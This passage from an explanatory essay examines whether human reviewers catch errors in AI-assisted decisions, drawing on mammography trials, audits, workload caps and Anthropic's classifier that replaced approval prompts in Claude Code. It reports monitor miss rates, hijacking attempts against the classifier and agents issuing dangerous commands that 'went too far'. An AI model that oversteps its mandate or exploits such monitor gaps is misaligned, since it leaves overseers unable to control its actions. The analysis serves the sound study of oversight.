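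The sorting may have helped because people miss more targets when targets are rare. In earlier studies of the same software, 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If that held in Sweden, the double-reading list contained about 56 detected cancers per 1,000 examinations and the single-reading list contained fewer than one. The trial can't separate the effect of the sorting from the effect of the marks, because the same women got both.

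The trial also does not show how often radiologists corrected the AI's mistakes. If the AI gave a woman with cancer a score of 3, her diagnosis depended on one radiologist who already knew that the score was low. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), a German study of 461,818 women, suggests that this knowledge matters. The software in that study labelled more than half of all examinations "normal". Radiologists who used it spent a median of 16 seconds on those examinations and 30 seconds on the ones it left unclassified.

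When at least one radiologist could see the software's label, radiologists found 20 cancers among 154,891 examinations labelled normal, or 13 per 100,000. When neither could see it, they found 25 among 107,164, or 23 per 100,000. The label may have made radiologists less careful, though the numbers are small and radiologists chose when to use the software. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the examinations labelled normal, the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% higher when radiologists read everything. Some of the researchers work for Vara, the company that makes the software.

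The same software also alerted radiologists when they found nothing in an image that it had rated highly suspicious. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and accepted 1,077, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses, or about one for every 11 alerts. They spent a median of 99 seconds on these examinations.

Other offices could copy the sorting but would find it harder to check the results. Biopsies and cancer registries eventually show which readings were wrong, but a welfare agency may never learn that it wrongly refused a claim. Sorting also fails if the machine is confident when it is wrong, because its worst errors then go to the group of cases that gets the least attention. An agency would have to keep reviewing a random sample of those cases to detect this problem.

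### Test cases, workload caps and rotation

There is much less evidence for the other common remedies. Mitchell and colleagues propose more than 20 ways to support people who oversee AI agents, but their paper includes no trial of them.

One proposal is to plant known errors routinely and give reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or more training. Airports already plant test images, and students in a laboratory found more rare letters when researchers added extra ones. Neither example shows that caseworkers would catch more of a program's real errors.

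An agency could test whether practice errors help by planting them in the files of half its reviewers for three months, then planting new kinds of error in everyone's files. If the practice raised the catch rate from 25% to 50%, about 58 new errors in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The actual number needed would be somewhat higher, because one careless reviewer can miss several errors.

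A workload cap is meant to give reviewers enough time for each case. Naito proposes estimating the burden of each submission from features a computer can count, such as the pages and claims in a patent application. The institution would admit only as much work as its reviewers could handle, and the rest would wait. In Naito's simulation, the cap delayed overload by a median of three years compared with only adding review capacity. In most runs, the advantage disappeared if the cap's effect faded within about six years.

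The simulation uses assumed growth rates and measures workload, not errors. A better reason to expect a cap to help is that patent examiners grant weaker patents when they have less time. But a cap wouldn't change what reviewers are rewarded for. A naviHealth case manager given twice as long per patient would still have had to keep stays within 1% of the algorithm's projection. Caps also make applicants wait, and for someone with no other income, waiting can be as harmful as a wrong decision.

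Mitchell and colleagues also recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks and shorter shifts. Research on vigilance suggests these measures could help people who watch screens for hours. They would do less for a Polish employment counsellor who had five minutes per client and had to justify every change in writing. Managers could test shorter shifts by randomly assigning people to long or short ones and planting the same errors in both, but Mitchell and colleagues cite no such trial for people who oversee AI agents.

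### Sampled audits and independent evidence

In a sampled audit, a second person rechecks a random selection of approved decisions, preferably without seeing the first reviewer's verdict. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 automated decisions, correct 100 real errors and approve the other 9,900. An auditor rechecks 300 of the approvals and finds that nine (3%) were wrong. At that rate, about 297 of the 9,900 approvals were wrong, so the reviewers caught about a quarter of all errors. Because the sample is small, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 15% to 42%.

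An audit measures the catch rate but won't raise it unless managers act on the result. Mitchell and colleagues suggest warning signs that take less work to collect, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. They caution that tracking these signs is workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge staff. Reviewers who know their employer is timing them may also leave files open longer without reading them.

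Reviewers also need something to compare the machine's answer with. A radiologist has the original image, but an evaluator who reads only the AI's explanation has no independent evidence to check it against. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), four groups of three people checked an AI system's marking of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. The groups then designed interfaces they thought would help, for example by showing the AI's strengths and weaknesses. The workshops did not test whether these designs would help people catch more errors.

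*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether independent evidence improves review, but with AI reviewers. They let through much less harm when they saw a command's actual effects than when they judged its text. Human reviewers might also benefit, since approval prompts often show them only the command.

### Replacing approval with an automated check

If people approve almost everything, an organisation might do better not to ask them. Anthropic made this argument when it stopped asking most Claude Code users to approve each action. A classifier, which is an AI model, now sorts the actions into safe and dangerous instead. In the company's experiment, the classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), while the human testers blocked 13.6%.

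| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

If the testers had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, they would have stopped six of the 116 commands it missed, raising the combined catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. They would have stopped about 16 at their usual rate of 13.6%, so these commands were probably harder for people to recognise too.

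These results support dropping approval prompts that people accept without reading. They are weaker evidence against using a reviewer who sees a few difficult cases a day and has time to investigate them, because Anthropic didn't test that arrangement. The company also hasn't removed people altogether. Claude Code goes back to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

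Anthropic ran the comparison on its own product, and it benefits when customers let its agents work for longer. Its announcement also doesn't include the share of harmless commands that the classifier blocked, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The classifier clearly doesn't block everything, since one customer, Gusto, reports at least one block in about 10% of sessions.

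Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval, compared with 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users had chosen their own settings, and an AI model graded the harm.

Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company working with Anthropic, also attacked the classifier with synthetic examples. Its miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. In another outside test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attempts to hijack Claude succeeded with the classifier on. This is weak evidence that the classifier works, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded when Anthropic's latest models ran without it. Wu and colleagues cite a higher miss rate from Anthropic, 17%, on real actions in which the agent had gone too far.

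Another objection is that the agent and the classifier may share blind spots, particularly if the same company trained both. Naito argues that a fallible checking system must itself be checked, and that someone who relies on an unchecked one is certifying work that nobody has reviewed. But people are also fallible, and a classifier is much easier to test, because a company can run it on thousands of planted commands overnight.

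Naito also warns that a lower error rate can produce more harm if the number of commands grows. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and the classifier 116. If agents no longer had to wait for approval and attempted eight times as many dangerous commands, the classifier would let through more than the testers did.

Accountability is a bigger problem outside software development. Developers who turn off approval prompts mostly risk their own work, but a benefits claimant doesn't choose how the agency checks its decisions. Without a reviewer, the claimant loses someone who could explain or change the decision. A nominal reviewer can't do much to explain or change it either, and may make it look as if the claimant has already had a fair hearing. Britain's looser rules on automated decisions often replace review of every case with review on request, which helps only people who know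 about the decision and have the energy to challenge it. Few of UnitedHealth's patients appealed, and each successful Robodebt appeal changed only the debt in question.

### Making agencies prove that oversight works

Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would require agencies to justify an algorithm and its human review in advance, rather than simply removing the reviewer. Agencies would first consider whether the algorithm is suitable for the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For other uses, the role of people would depend on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A reliable algorithm could make routine decisions largely alone, while people would make decisions that need discretion if the algorithm is unreliable. In intermediate cases, people would keep deciding unless research showed that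 the algorithm helped them.

If the plan includes human reviewers, the agency would have to test whether they can do the job. Green suggests starting with laboratory experiments on ordinary people, which are quick and can reveal design faults, then repeating them with the staff who would use the system. The agency would publish the results and would need approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar process for surveillance technology, which city departments can't use until the council has discussed their report in public and approved it. After approval, the agency would monitor how staff used the algorithm, including whether their overrides differed by race.

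Green's proposal would also make it harder to blame junior staff. When Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the software blamed the investigators, even though the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Under the proposal, he would have had to defend using the system before anyone made an arrest.

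Critics would probably reply that such trials cost too much and take too long. The Swedish trial enrolled its first woman in April 2021, and its final results came out in January 2026. If AI-supported reading is better, women elsewhere went without it while their screening programmes waited for proof. A small agency couldn't afford such a trial, and might keep a worse manual process because nobody requires evidence that it works.

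Some tests can be smaller. If 20 caseworkers each spent two seven-hour days on files with known answers, the test would take 280 hours of staff time, plus the time needed to prepare the files. It could show before launch that reviewers miss most errors, but not how they would behave after a year. Even a much larger test would have cost far less than the roughly A$565 million that Robodebt lost.

Software updates are harder to deal with. The Swedish radiologists used one version of their AI system throughout the trial, but a supplier may change a language model several times a year. Reviewers who caught the old version's errors may miss the new one's. Repeating the full approval process for every update would delay useful corrections along with harmful changes. Green's continued monitoring would avoid that delay, but a bad update could harm people before the agency noticed.
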